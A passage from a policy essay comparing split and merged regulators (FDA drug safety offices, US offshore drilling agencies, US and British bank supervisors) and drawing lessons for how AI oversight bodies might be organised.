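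The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the government on health, to study the problem. Its committee held confidential discussions with more than 30 current FDA staff and released its report in September 2006. *A Culture of Safety* (2007), the report's chapter on the drug centre, accepted much of the critics' diagnosis. It described a divide between the offices, which managers dismissed as a squabble. It also cited a government survey in which 18% of 401 staff said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations.

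Even so, the committee wanted to keep both offices in the same centre. It recommended putting a member of the safety staff on every review team and giving the two offices joint authority over safety actions after approval. Its main argument was that reviewers spend years learning about a drug, and a separate agency might lose that knowledge. It also thought that regulators have to weigh a drug's harms against its benefits. Safety staff who never saw the evidence of benefit had a reputation for being too cautious, and working on approvals would show them that evidence.

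A later case supports the committee's worry about judging harm in isolation. After reports of depression, aggression and suicide among people taking the stop-smoking drug Chantix, the FDA required a boxed warning in 2009. It also required a randomised trial, which found similar rates of serious psychiatric problems with Chantix, another stop-smoking drug, nicotine patches and a placebo. The FDA removed the warning after advisers discussed the results in 2016. Chantix had helped more people quit than the placebo did, so the warning may have harmed some smokers' health by deterring them from taking it.

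The committee's answer to the conflict of interest, joint authority for the two offices, was less convincing. It gives safety staff more influence, but its effect depends on what happens when the offices disagree. Before approval, a veto by either office keeps a doubtful drug away from patients. After approval the drug is already on sale, so requiring both offices to agree to a warning lets the original reviewers block a warning about a drug they approved.

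As an invented example, suppose each office recognises 80% of real dangers and raises a false alarm about 10% of safe drugs, and their errors are independent. If either office can impose a warning, the FDA acts on 96% of real dangers but also on 19% of safe drugs. If both must agree, it acts on only 64% of real dangers and 1% of safe drugs. The first rule would have suited Vioxx and the second Chantix. Anyone proposing "joint authority" for an AI regulator has to say whether either office could act alone or both would have to agree.

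The committee assumed that separate organisations would work "in isolation from one another". That is a risk of separation, but it isn't inevitable. A law could give a separate safety body the reviewers' files and the right to question the reviewers, while leaving the decision with people who hadn't approved the drug. The committee did warn that Congress might have to impose larger structural changes if its milder recommendations failed to restore trust.

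### What the 2007 amendments changed

Congress strengthened the FDA without creating an independent safety body. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 let the agency require studies of drugs already on sale, order safety changes to labels, impose plans for managing a drug's risks, and fine companies that didn't comply. The act also required a monitoring system that could draw on the records of at least 100 million patients by July 2012. The centre's annual spending on the safety of marketed drugs rose from about $54 million in 2006 to $139 million in 2008.

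The Act did less to change the balance between the offices. It required the FDA to consult both on certain decisions about risk plans. The drug centre went further in June 2008, promising in the FDA's *Memorandum of Agreement* to give the two offices' views equal weight on significant safety issues. If their heads couldn't agree, the centre's director would decide, with a written record of both positions. But the reviewers' side kept the power to withdraw an approval, and the agreement didn't formally bind the FDA.

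This arrangement is closer to an appeal than to a veto. It prevents deadlock, and the written record makes objections harder to suppress. But the person who settles the dispute also runs the centre that approved the drug, so the process is only partly independent of the review division.

A year later, GAO interviewed 52 FDA employees in small groups for *Drug Safety* (2009). Several safety staff said they now consistently received replies to their recommendations, and most participants thought their office's role had grown. Yet most of the safety staff said the new-drugs office's opinion still carried more weight. The FDA had transferred only one decision to the safety office, the approval of brand names, which matters because doctors and pharmacists can confuse drugs with similar names. It planned to transfer two more responsibilities but had set no date.

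The safety office was also growing. By 2009 it had 193 staff to the new-drugs office's 928, a ratio of less than one to five, compared with almost one to seven in 2005. An internal review suggested that it might still need to more than double by 2011. These interviews are too few to represent all staff, and better relations between offices don't prove that patients were safer. But they do suggest that money and a duty to reply can improve a divided system without merging it.

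The new-drugs office had meanwhile created a safety management post in each of its 17 review divisions. Racoosin, who held such posts from 2011 until 2025, counts among her main lessons that drug safety is collaborative and that the 2007 powers helped. That is an insider's opinion, but the posts are a practical compromise because they put someone responsible for safety among the reviewers and keep a separate office that can disagree with them.

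### The two offices in 2026

The division has survived staff cuts and reorganisation at the FDA. The agency let go 3,500 employees in 2025 and is now hiring about 2,200, according to NOTUS's *The FDA Is Officially Codifying DOGE-Era Changes*. That report also describes a 2026 reorganisation that won't drastically change the roles of the FDA's centres. Pink Sheet's *All US FDA Product Centers May Merge Under Planned Agency Reorganization* described a more radical plan to combine all product reviews, but an FDA (2026) organisation chart from 27 October still shows both offices reporting to the drug centre's director.

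The safety office has had steadier leadership than the centre above it. Gerald Dal Pan, who signed the 2008 agreement as the office's head, was still in charge in October 2026. The centre's director lost her post in May, within days of the FDA commissioner's resignation (Drug Topics, *CDER, CBER Directors Removed as FDA Leadership Changes Continue*, 2026). Her permanent successor, Michael Davis, was in place by September (RAPS, 2026). If disputes still go to the director, turnover in that post matters more to the safety office than a new organisational chart does. A director who expects to leave soon may be reluctant to overrule the larger office.

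### Drugs stay the same and AI models change

A drug's active ingredient does not change after approval, so the FDA can combine reports from different years, and a risk that takes 18 months to appear is still worth discovering. Graham's study took nearly three years. An AI developer could replace a model several times in that period, and a study of the first version might be of little use in judging the latest. Adding a tool can change the risk even if the model stays the same, for example by letting an assistant issue prescriptions it could previously only recommend.

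This weakens the case for dividing AI oversight into one office before release and another after it. Each substantial update raises the pre-release questions again, as it would in Utah's prescribing pilot. The people monitoring a system also need to know exactly what changed. If the reviewers keep the version history to themselves, the monitors could combine complaints about three versions of a system and miss a fault in one of them.

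Doctors find new uses for drugs after approval. For example, the FDA has had to deal with serious neurological harm from steroid injections near the spine, a use it hadn't approved. General-purpose AI models have far more unplanned uses, so monitoring them matters at least as much as monitoring drugs.

Like the safety office, AI monitors would have trouble detecting common harms. People will probably report a chatbot that tells a patient to drink bleach. They are less likely to notice one that makes slightly more dosing errors than a pharmacist would, just as doctors didn't notice the extra heart attacks. Developers can investigate such differences much faster than drug companies can, by randomly assigning users to two versions and comparing the results. An AI regulator would need the power to demand those comparisons, much as the FDA needed the power to require trials.

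AI developers can also undo a change quickly. A monitoring office could be allowed to suspend a new tool or version for 30 days on its own, but have to decide jointly with the reviewers on any longer restriction. Withdrawing a drug for a month could leave patients without treatment, whereas a hospital could often go back to last month's software if the developer had kept it available.

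## US offshore drilling: one agency split after a disaster and reunited in 2026

Critics of the FDA wanted someone other than the reviewers who had approved a drug to decide what to do about its dangers. The US Interior Department, which manages federal land and waters, made a similar change for offshore oil in 2011, when it took safety inspection away from the agency that sold companies the right to drill. It put the two jobs back together in July 2026.

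Both reorganisations concerned the separation of promotion from safety, one of the four other separations described at the start. Neither was meant to separate people who understood the design of a well from people who knew how crews ran a rig.

### One agency with three jobs

From 1982 to 2010 the Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, inspected their rigs and collected the government's share of the revenue. The Interior Department created MMS to undo an earlier split, in which the Bureau of Land Management ran the lease sales while the US Geological Survey supervised the leases and collected the royalties (Carrigan 2012, *Structured to Fail?*, dissertation). Under that split, applications piled up and companies took oil without reporting it. A commission found that poor royalty collection was costing the government several hundred million dollars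 a year. The House Appropriations Committee blamed the division of work for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars" and supported the merger.

| Period | Leasing | Safety inspection | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1982 | Bureau of Land Management | Geological Survey | Geological Survey |
| 1982 to 2010 | MMS, offshore division | MMS, offshore division | MMS, revenue division |
| October 2011 to July 2026 | Bureau of Ocean Energy Management | Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |
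| Since July 2026 | Marine Minerals Administration | Marine Minerals Administration | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |

Before 2010, few people thought MMS had too many responsibilities. Carrigan notes in a later paper that the reform proposals of the time would have further combined the government's work on oil and minerals, possibly in a single body.

### What investigators found

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded over a BP well in nearly 5,000 feet of water, killing 11 people. About 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico over the next 87 days. A national commission concluded in 2011 that making one agency responsible for both leasing and safety had led to "a confusion of goals that weakened the agency's effectiveness" and left it more open to outside pressure (quoted in Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an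 outsize challenge*).

There was plenty of evidence that MMS was too close to the industry. The department's inspector general found that staff at the MMS office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted meals and tickets to sports events from drilling companies and gone on hunting trips with industry employees, though this had stopped by 2007. Some MMS scientists told reporters anonymously that managers routinely overruled them when their studies pointed to environmental risks.

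The agency's technical work was also weak. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reports that MMS accepted a BP spill plan that listed walruses among the Gulf's mammals and didn't discuss how to stop a deepwater blowout. Six years earlier, a consultant had warned that the devices meant to stop blowouts might not work in deep water, but MMS had required no changes.

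According to GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012), MMS approved 3,249 exploration plans between January 2000 and the day before the explosion, 97% of them without a full environmental assessment of the site. Plans that used new or unusual technology were supposed to get one, but the department had no clear criteria for what counted as new.

The inspectors' knowledge and their closeness to the industry both came from having worked in it. One Lake Charles employee said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the platforms they inspected, and that some had known the crews all their lives. Elizabeth Birnbaum, the agency's former director, told the commission that no school taught what inspectors needed to know. Splitting the agency couldn't solve this, because a separate safety bureau would still need people who had worked on rigs.

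### Who got what in 2011

A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar decided to break up MMS because of its "three distinct and conflicting missions" (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, 2011). The revenue staff left first, in October 2010, which was easy because they already worked separately. Separating leasing from safety took another year.

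The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, the leasing bureau, planned lease sales, reviewed companies' exploration and development plans, and carried out environmental studies. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, the safety bureau, wrote safety standards, reviewed drilling permits, inspected rigs and platforms, and imposed fines.

To drill a new well, a company therefore needed the leasing bureau to approve its exploration plan and the safety bureau to approve its permit. On paper, either bureau could stop the well. But both belonged to the Interior Department, whose secretary was responsible for leasing and safety.

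The two bureaus also had to work together on pipelines, geological data, companies' financial guarantees and requests for lower royalties. A taskforce of more than 65 staff identified 49 points where one bureau's work depended on the other's, and found that 16 needed new policies. For example, the engineers reviewing a drilling permit and the staff reviewing the exploration plan both needed access to the permit information.

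The split kept much of the technical and operational expertise together, because the engineers who checked permits and the inspectors who visited the rigs both went to the safety bureau. Environmental analysis was separated from safety inspection but stayed with leasing, so scientists who felt that managers had overruled them to keep the leasing programme moving still worked for the bureau that ran it.

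### What auditors could measure

The visible costs of the split were modest. By November 2011 the department had paid a consultant about $7 million, compared with the roughly $13 billion a year in royalties and other payments that the agency had been handling. To coordinate, the two bureaus signed a general agreement and six narrower ones, wrote many procedures, and had their deputy directors meet at least quarterly. In New Orleans they stayed in the same building, where an official expected staff to "walk down the hall" to settle problems. Nobody seems to have added up the staff time this coordination took.

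The benefits were harder to measure. GAO didn't evaluate the reorganisation's effect on oversight, because the change was too recent. Its inspection data end on 30 September 2011, the day before the two bureaus opened. A later comparison would also have had a poor baseline, because the department's database lacked correction dates for about half of the violations inspectors had found since 2000.

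After the explosion, at about the same time as the split, the department also began requiring independent checks of blowout preventers, proof that companies could contain a runaway well, and an environmental assessment for every deepwater drilling plan. If drilling has become safer since 2011, these rules may explain more of the improvement than the new structure does.

Counting disasters doesn't help much in judging the split either. Suppose a spill on this scale happens on average once every 28 years, roughly as long as MMS existed. The chance of having none during the 15 years of separation would then be almost 60%, even if the split had made no difference.

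Later audits show that independence did not quickly fix the safety bureau's problems. In 2016 GAO found that the bureau still hadn't fully fixed the weaknesses in investigation, environmental compliance and enforcement identified after Deepwater Horizon. That July the bureau also had only six full-time training staff, and the leasing bureau had nobody to develop courses, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report calls on DOI to evaluate post-Macondo staff upgrade steps*.

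The safety bureau had its own director and a single mission, but its leaders still failed to use operational knowledge that existed inside the bureau. According to Petroleum News, GAO found that they had made little effort to get advice on their reforms from experienced regional staff, and that the reforms had not been carried out successfully as a result.

MMS had a similar problem before the split, even though its plan reviewers and environmental analysts worked in the same division. For about 15% of the 1,466 approved plans that companies had amended, the analysts finished before the last amendments arrived. In one case, they hadn't seen the company's final estimate of the worst possible spill. The reviewers were supposed to tell the analysts about important changes but didn't always do so, and the computer system didn't record whether they had.

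These two failures are more useful for arranging AI oversight than the split itself. Putting evaluators and hospital staff in one office wouldn't guarantee that the evaluators heard when a hospital changed how it planned to use a system. Staff in a mixed office need a duty to share such changes as much as the FAA's separate offices did.

### Carrigan's defence of the combined agency

Carrigan argues that MMS's combined functions explain less of its failure than most people think. He considers possible conflicts between revenue and safety and between leasing and safety.

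His argument about revenue is persuasive. Platform inspectors had little reason to think about royalties. In 2008, 69% of the agency's engineering and investigation staff worked in Louisiana, while most of its accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and less than 1% in Louisiana. The two divisions' computer systems weren't fully linked, and the offshore staff sometimes failed to pass on corrected production figures that the royalty staff needed.

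If MMS had neglected safety to raise more money, it should have been good at raising money. GAO's reports suggest it wasn't. Between 1986 and 2009, GAO published 34 reports mainly about MMS's royalty work and only seven mainly about its offshore work. Critics also objected that Congress let the offshore division keep some of the rent from leases. Carrigan answers that the rent came from leases that weren't yet producing, so a division that wanted more of it would have had a reason to delay drilling. Congress also set in advance the amount the division could keep.

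Carrigan's budget figures show that in the 15 years to 1997, the offshore division's budget fell by 38% after inflation and its regulatory programme lost 24%, while the revenue division grew. He takes this as a sign that the divisions were competing for money, and so were less likely to be working together to maximise revenue. But the figures could also mean that Congress paid to repair royalty collection with money that could have gone to inspections. In that case, the agency's revenue problems could have harmed safety even if inspectors never considered royalties in their work.

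Leasing and safety were not separated in this way, and Carrigan accepts that their goals could have clashed. He argues that politicians largely decided which goal took priority. In the agency's first 13 years, its staff testified at 21 congressional hearings that included substantial discussion of offshore regulation, but at only one in the next 15 years. In 1995 Congress suspended royalties on some deepwater leases. Over the following five years, the average water depth of oil production increased by almost 18 feet a month, compared with less than four feet a month before.

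A good safety record made expansion look reasonable. Offshore operations spilled almost 380,000 barrels between 1965 and 1970 but only 10,000 between 1992 and 1997. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills". Carrigan points out that such a record can hide rare, extreme risks, just as the space shuttle's safe landings hid the danger from foam.

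But the national commission thought that combining the two missions had made MMS more vulnerable to political pressure. The head of a separate safety bureau has no lease sale to deliver and can object as an equal. Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, told Northey and Stevenson that the split automatically put a safety official in regular meetings with the department's political leaders. Before the split, safety had mostly come up after an incident. He thinks a combined agency could give safety the same prominence if its leaders wanted to.

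A reserved seat at those meetings would be an easy way to protect AI testers too. The American testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also has an interest in helping the industry grow.

Carrigan's own statistics give the critics some support. He compared 144 federal agencies using the scores that the White House budget office gave their programmes between 2002 and 2008. Regulators with other major duties scored 32% lower than regulators without them and 17% lower than agencies that didn't regulate, according to a Cato Institute review of his book. The scores are imperfect because the executive branch was grading its own work.

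Carrigan doesn't conclude that governments should split all these agencies. Governments may have combined the functions because the work needed a lot of coordination, in which case the agencies might have done even worse with the functions separated. His comparison can't settle this because it doesn't show how the same agency would have performed under the other arrangement. Studies of bank supervisors that merged come closer to showing that.

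### The bureaus reunited

The Interior Department announced the merger on 3 April 2026 in *Department of the Interior Begins Transition to Marine Minerals Administration* (2026), promising better coordination across leasing, permits, inspections and environmental oversight. Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order creating the new agency on 10 July. Revenue collection remains separate.

The department has thus reunited leasing and safety, whose goals were more likely to clash, and kept apart the two functions that Carrigan found fairly harmless to combine. But leasing and safety depend on each other more than either does on revenue, so his argument about coordination favours the merger.

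The Interior Department says in its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, that the divided structure duplicated executives, administration and computer systems and made it harder to deploy staff where they were needed. The 49 links between the bureaus suggest that coordination was a real burden. The department also says that the safety rules introduced after 2010 remain in force, and that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operational failures rather than the organisation of MMS.

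That last point only partly answers the critics. The companies can be to blame for the blowout and the regulator for missing the warning signs. Strict rules also depend on inspectors willing to shut down a rig, and the order presents the merger as a way to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities.

Juliette Kayyem, the Obama administration's designated head of the national incident command for the spill, told Northey and Stevenson that when one agency does both jobs, the push for licensing "starts to overwhelm". She also objected to the emphasis on efficiency, because safety rules are supposed to slow companies down. The commission's lead investigator called the plan "exceedingly reckless", according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026).

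Staff cuts may do more harm than the merger. The two bureaus had about 1,500 full-time staff under President Biden and about 1,000 in April 2026. The administration's budget proposal would cut staff by 20%, to 874, and funding by 42%. The new agency would then have 42% fewer people than the two bureaus had under Biden, but it would oversee more lease sales and a new seabed mining industry. Burgum says he wants "more inspectors" and has pointed to savings from centralising communications, computing and personnel work. To add inspectors under this plan, he would have to cut other jobs even more deeply.

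Separation hadn't protected the safety bureau's staff from political pressure either. In autumn 2025, its top official in Alaska wrote in a public comment that cuts had left his office "below sustainable levels". After the comment made the news, the administration put him on leave.

On 8 July, two days before Burgum signed the order, four Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to review the merger. In their letter, published by the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee (2026), they called the separation a "firewall" between development and safety. They wanted to know whether the department had set measurable objectives, whether the new agency would have enough scientific expertise, and how it would protect its decisions from outside influence. GAO confirmed that it had received the request and was deciding whether to accept it.

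Within a week of the order, the new agency proposed auctioning more than 31 million acres off American Samoa for seabed mining on 19 November, according to MarineLink's *US Proposes Seabed Mining Lease of Blocks Off American Samoa* (2026). In August the department proposed another sale, described in Offshore Engineer's *US Proposes Seabed Mining Auction off Northern Mariana Islands* (2026). These proposals don't show that the agency is neglecting safety, because routine inspections don't make the news the way lease sales do.

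It is too early to know whether the merger has made drilling more or less safe. The agency's director has until April 2027 to settle its structure, including who has authority over safety enforcement, and until July 2027 to report on inspections. A year without a major spill would be weak evidence of safety, because major spills are rare. The agency's structure will be better evidence, especially whether the head of safety can refuse a drilling permit without asking the person responsible for selling leases.

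## Bank supervision: regulators split, rotated and merged

Two cases in US banking give better evidence of cause and effect than any of the disasters in spaceflight, aviation or drilling. They let researchers come close to seeing how the same banks would have fared under a different regulator, which nobody can do for oil rigs. In one, a fixed schedule has sent different examiners into the same banks. In the other, a group of banks changed supervisor all at once when Congress closed the agency responsible for them.

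The American supervisors belonged to different levels of government or oversaw different types of bank, and Britain later divided its regulator by mandate, so these cases don't test a separation of technical from operational expertise. Most of these bodies employed much the same kind of expert, an examiner who reads loan files and questions managers. The nearest thing to operational expertise is the local knowledge of American state supervisors, who may know a town's employers and borrowers better than a federal examiner does.

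### Two examiners taking turns

An American bank can choose a state or federal charter, and the charter determines who supervises it. That choice makes simple comparisons between supervisors misleading. If banks with state supervisors get better ratings, the supervisors may be lenient, the banks may be sounder, or banks with something to hide may have picked a lenient supervisor.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a rule that Congress introduced in 1994 to reduce paperwork. State-chartered banks had faced both a state and a federal examination in the same year. After the change, state and federal supervisors took turns examining each bank, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. The federal examiners came from the Federal Reserve if the bank was a member, and otherwise from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).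 Because the schedule determined which supervisor examined a bank, the bank was no more likely to be in trouble when a federal examination was due than when a state one was. A consistent difference between the two sets of ratings must therefore come from the supervisors, or from how banks behave when they expect one or the other.

The study covers 1996 to 2010. Examiners rate a bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble) after scoring six areas, including its capital, loans and management. A bad rating makes deposit insurance more expensive and can block a merger. Only banks whose last rating was 1 or 2 took part in the rotation, and most were small. In 1996 the average Federal Reserve member in the sample had assets of $160 million.

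Federal examiners gave the same banks worse ratings than state examiners did. The gap was about a third of the typical variation in a bank's rating over time. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and 45% of the upgrades, so a bank's rating tended to worsen in federal years and partly recover in state years. They downgraded banks about 1.6 times as often as state examiners across the whole sample, and 2.7 times as often among banks that the Federal Reserve examined. The paper's abstract puts the overall figure at almost twice as often. The gap in ratings was widest for management, the score that leaves the most room for judgement.

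When federal examiners were in charge, banks held slightly more capital, reported more bad loans and made less profit, while their lending grew at about the same rate. Some banks began adjusting their figures in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. If these adjustments made them look healthier than they were, the true gap in strictness is larger than measured.

### Was the stricter examiner right?

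A tough examiner might just be wrong more often, so Agarwal and colleagues checked what later happened to the banks that the two supervisors disagreed about. A bank was 40% more likely to become a "problem bank" later if the gap between its harsher federal ratings and its state ratings was one standard deviation wider.

That result is partly circular, because a problem bank is one that supervisors have rated 4 or 5, and an examiner who was harsh on a bank in the past may be harsh on it again. The researchers allowed for each bank's average past rating, which reduces this circularity but doesn't remove it. Their other evidence avoids it. States with unusually lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the government's bailout money by September 2012. But those states may have differed in other ways, and the researchers don't treat the link as proof that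 leniency caused the failures. In the published 2014 abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators*, they write only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

State examiners found less than federal examiners and tended to reverse federal downgrades. They were also most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when banks most need a careful examination. This weakens the case for alternating strict and lenient examiners, which might otherwise make sense because a light inspection between thorough ones could save money and catch most problems.

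The other possibility is that bankers tell a friendly examiner things they would hide from a tough one, just as AI companies may share more with testers who can't fine them. Agarwal and colleagues reply that banks already had both kinds of examiner before 1994, so rotating them couldn't have added this benefit. That is a good argument against rotation, but friendly examiners may still learn more. The study didn't measure what bankers disclosed.

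### Joint visits and alternating visits

For a second comparison, the researchers followed state-chartered banks for eight quarters before and after the rotation began, when the banks switched from having both examiners in each cycle to having one at a time. They matched each bank with a similar nationally chartered bank or savings institution whose supervision hadn't changed in this way.

After the switch, the rotating banks' ratings improved relative to the matched banks'. The rotating banks also held slightly less capital, reported fewer bad loans and had lower expenses. The researchers think supervision had become more lenient, though better ratings and fewer reported bad loans could also mean that the banks had become healthier. The researchers' interpretation relies on the assumption that the stricter examiner's view had prevailed when both examined a bank together.

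An invented example shows how much the choice of examiner can matter. Suppose a strict examiner finds a serious problem 80% of the time and a lenient one 40% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Two years of examinations | Number of examinations | Chance that nobody finds the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Strict examiner both years | 2 | 4% |
| Strict and lenient examiners taking turns | 2 | 12% |
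| Both examiners each year | 4 | 1.4% |

Alternating the two examiners takes as much work as using the strict one twice and misses three times as many problems. Sending both each year catches the most, but it doubles the work and helps only if the lenient examiner can't persuade the strict one to drop a finding. The example also leaves out false alarms, which would count against the strict examiner if many of the extra findings were mistaken.

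### Why state supervisors were more lenient

Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap between federal and state ratings. State supervisors might care more about the local economy ("control"), lack money and skill ("confusion"), or favour banks for their own benefit ("corruption"). To tell these apart, the researchers looked at where and when the gap was widest.

| One standard deviation of change | Gap between federal and state ratings |
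|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | About 50% wider |
| Weaker growth in house prices | About 20% wider |
| Fewer state examiners moving on to jobs in finance | About 25% wider |
| Less of the state's budget spent on training | About 10% wider |
| Fewer examiners per bank | No clear link |
| More corruption convictions of officials | No clear link |

Local interests had the largest effect. A downgrade can lead to a bank's closure or its sale to an out-of-state competitor, which may reduce local jobs and lending. State officials can reasonably worry about this, but the rating is supposed to describe the bank's condition, so high local unemployment shouldn't raise it.

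Staff quality mattered too, though the number of staff apparently didn't. States that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more examiners with over five years' experience, were closer to the federal standard. An AI regulator that reports only how many evaluators it employs therefore leaves out some of the most useful information, namely their training and experience.

The finding on jobs in finance is harder to interpret. States where many examiners left for such jobs were stricter with banks. The researchers take this as evidence against the "revolving door", the idea that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them, and suggest that private employers hire the best examiners. However, they use the same number to measure both the temptation of these jobs and the examiners' talent, so the effect of talent could be hiding a smaller effect of temptation. The number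 also comes from CVs that former examiners posted on a networking site.

State supervisors were also more lenient with larger banks. This fits all three explanations, because large banks employ more people, are harder to understand and pay higher fees to the state. An earlier draft, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), gave capture by the industry as part of the explanation, but the 2013 version found no support for corruption. Even so, a bank benefits in much the same way whether its supervisor wants to protect local jobs or has been promised a job at the bank.

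Banks could also choose where to set up. States with more lenient supervisors attracted more new banks, through either new charters or relocation. AI developers that can choose their own verifier could similarly pick a lenient one.

### Closing the thrift supervisor

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw thrifts, which are savings banks that mainly lend for housing. It depended on fees from the institutions it supervised, and a large lender could move under its supervision by changing its charter. Countrywide Financial did so in 2007, after its previous federal supervisors had looked more closely at its property appraisals and criticised some of its mortgages, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis that Agarwal and colleagues cite.

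Washington Mutual, a thrift with $300 billion in assets, became the largest bank failure in US history in September 2008. A Senate investigation found that its fees had made up as much as 15% of the revenue of its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). The FDIC had good reason to check the OTS's work because it would have had to cover insured deposits if the bank failed. But the two agencies argued over the bank's rating while its condition worsened, and the FDIC could provide only a limited check because the OTS controlled the loan files and resisted giving FDIC examiners access to them.

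Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and in 2011 most of its thrifts went to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which already supervised national banks. State-chartered thrifts went to the FDIC. In *The Death of a Regulator*, João Granja and Christian Leuz used this change to study how stricter supervision affects lending. They compared former OTS thrifts, before and after the transfer, with banks whose supervisor had stayed the same. To allow for differences in local demand, they compared lenders in the same counties.

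After supervision of the former OTS thrifts became stricter, they increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10% relative to the comparison group, despite the common objection that banks forced to admit losses will lend less. The increase was concentrated in thrifts with plenty of capital and in those most affected by the new regime. A retreat from mortgages after the housing crash explained only part of the increase. Granja and Leuz conclude that strict supervisors can correct weaknesses in how a bank's managers assess and run its lending, as well as make the bank hold more capital.

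The comparison isolates the supervisor's effect less well than the rotation does, because every thrift changed supervisor at about the same time, soon after a housing crisis that had hit thrifts especially hard and while other new rules were coming in. More small-business lending isn't necessarily good either, since some of the loans may have failed later. But the result is a reason not to assume that a stricter AI regulator must reduce the use of AI. For example, a hospital that has to record its night-time checks might manage the triage assistant well enough to use it in more wards.

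### Britain divides one regulator in two

When the financial crisis began, Britain had a single financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). It oversaw both firms' ability to survive losses (prudential supervision) and how they treated customers and behaved in markets (conduct supervision). The first British bank to get into trouble was Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets. When those markets froze in 2007, its customers queued in the street to withdraw their savings.

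In *The Supervision of Northern Rock* (2008), the FSA's internal auditors found that supervisors hadn't pressed the bank's managers hard enough about its weaknesses as markets changed, that senior staff had done too little to check the supervisors' work, and that too few people were assigned to the bank. After an assessment in 2006, the FSA had planned to wait three years before the next full one. Two of the three departments that handled Northern Rock during the period they reviewed mainly supervised insurers. Having banking experts elsewhere in the organisation was little help if the people responsible for the bank specialised in something else.

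HBOS, a much larger bank, failed in 2008 and needed a rescue. In *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), the two successor regulators concluded that the FSA had put too few resources into the prudential supervision of large banks and paid too little attention to the quality of HBOS's loans and its access to cash. Supervisors had spent much of their time introducing new international capital rules and a programme on treating customers fairly.

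These findings support the case for a separate prudential regulator, because work on customers was competing with work on solvency. But work on the capital rules was also prudential, so a specialised regulator would still have faced that distraction. The report also described political pressure for a "light touch", which a new organisation wouldn't necessarily have resisted in 2006.

The government argued in 2010 that one body couldn't give enough attention to everything from global investment banks to small financial advisers, and that the two kinds of supervision needed different approaches. In April 2013 it replaced the FSA with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which became part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Either regulator can block a new bank, because the PRA grants permission but needs the FCA's consent to do so. The PRA can also stop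 the FCA from taking certain actions that might threaten financial stability, but the FCA has no matching power over the PRA.

The split follows mandates, but it also separates knowledge. Prudential staff study balance sheets, while conduct staff learn how firms sell products and handle complaints. Some problems require both kinds of knowledge. When British banks had to compensate customers for mis-sold payment protection insurance, the bill ran to tens of billions of pounds and affected the banks' capital. Someone had to connect what a conduct regulator could see of the mis-selling with what a prudential regulator could see of the capital.

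There is no study of the British split comparable to the two American ones. The FSA had already begun strengthening its supervision after Northern Rock, and had separated prudential and conduct work internally in 2012. New capital rules and the move into the Bank of England also changed supervision. If British banks are safer now, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from dividing supervision between two regulators.

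### Duplication and another merger

The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found in 2014 that the PRA and FCA together cost more to run than the single FSA they replaced. In 2025 a House of Lords committee heard complaints from firms about overlapping demands and slow decisions, and published its conclusions in *Growing Pains*. Firms have an interest in lighter supervision, but only they have to give both regulators the same information.

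The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) began work in 2015 as a third regulator, a subsidiary of the FCA with its own legal powers. Its job was to promote competition, innovation and the interests of people who use payment systems. The government now wants to abolish it and move its work into the FCA, because some firms have to deal with three regulators and the cost falls most heavily on small firms, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Leave MoU Unchanged as Planned PSR Consolidation Awaits Primary Legislation* (2026).

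The PSR is closing for reasons other than failure. In the speech presenting the bill, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]*, the government credited it with effectively encouraging competition and innovation. Most of the 30 responses to the government's consultation supported the merger, but about 25 of them came from financial firms and industry associations. The UK government's *A Streamlined Approach to Payment Systems Regulation* (2026) also acknowledges many respondents' warning that changing the law wouldn't by itself simplify regulation. Much would depend on how the FCA used its new powers.

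The government plans to give the FCA duties equivalent to the PSR's and to keep the vetoes that the Bank of England and the PRA have over payment regulation. Those duties should keep payments on the FCA's agenda, though they can't guarantee attention. Some respondents wanted the law to require the FCA to keep working on payment fraud. Lord Holmes of Richmond and Baroness Neville-Rolfe also objected that the bill removed the PSR from the rules on who sits on the FCA's advisory panels and put no payments representative in its place. They proposed an amendment, published by UK Parliament, to fill the gap. A small team that joins a large regulator can lose influence through details like this, even if all its legal duties survive.

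The bill had its first reading in the House of Lords in May 2026 and reached the Commons in September. UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) shows that it had not become law by 27 November. The PSR keeps its powers until the bill becomes law, but Regulation Tomorrow's *PSR Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) reports that some PSR staff have already transferred and do PSR work from teams in the FCA. The regulators were able to put staff in the same teams before their legal powers were merged. An AI regulator could likewise put evaluators and practitioners in the same teams, and learn how well they work together before deciding whether to combine their offices.

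### The number of regulators, their incentives or their staff

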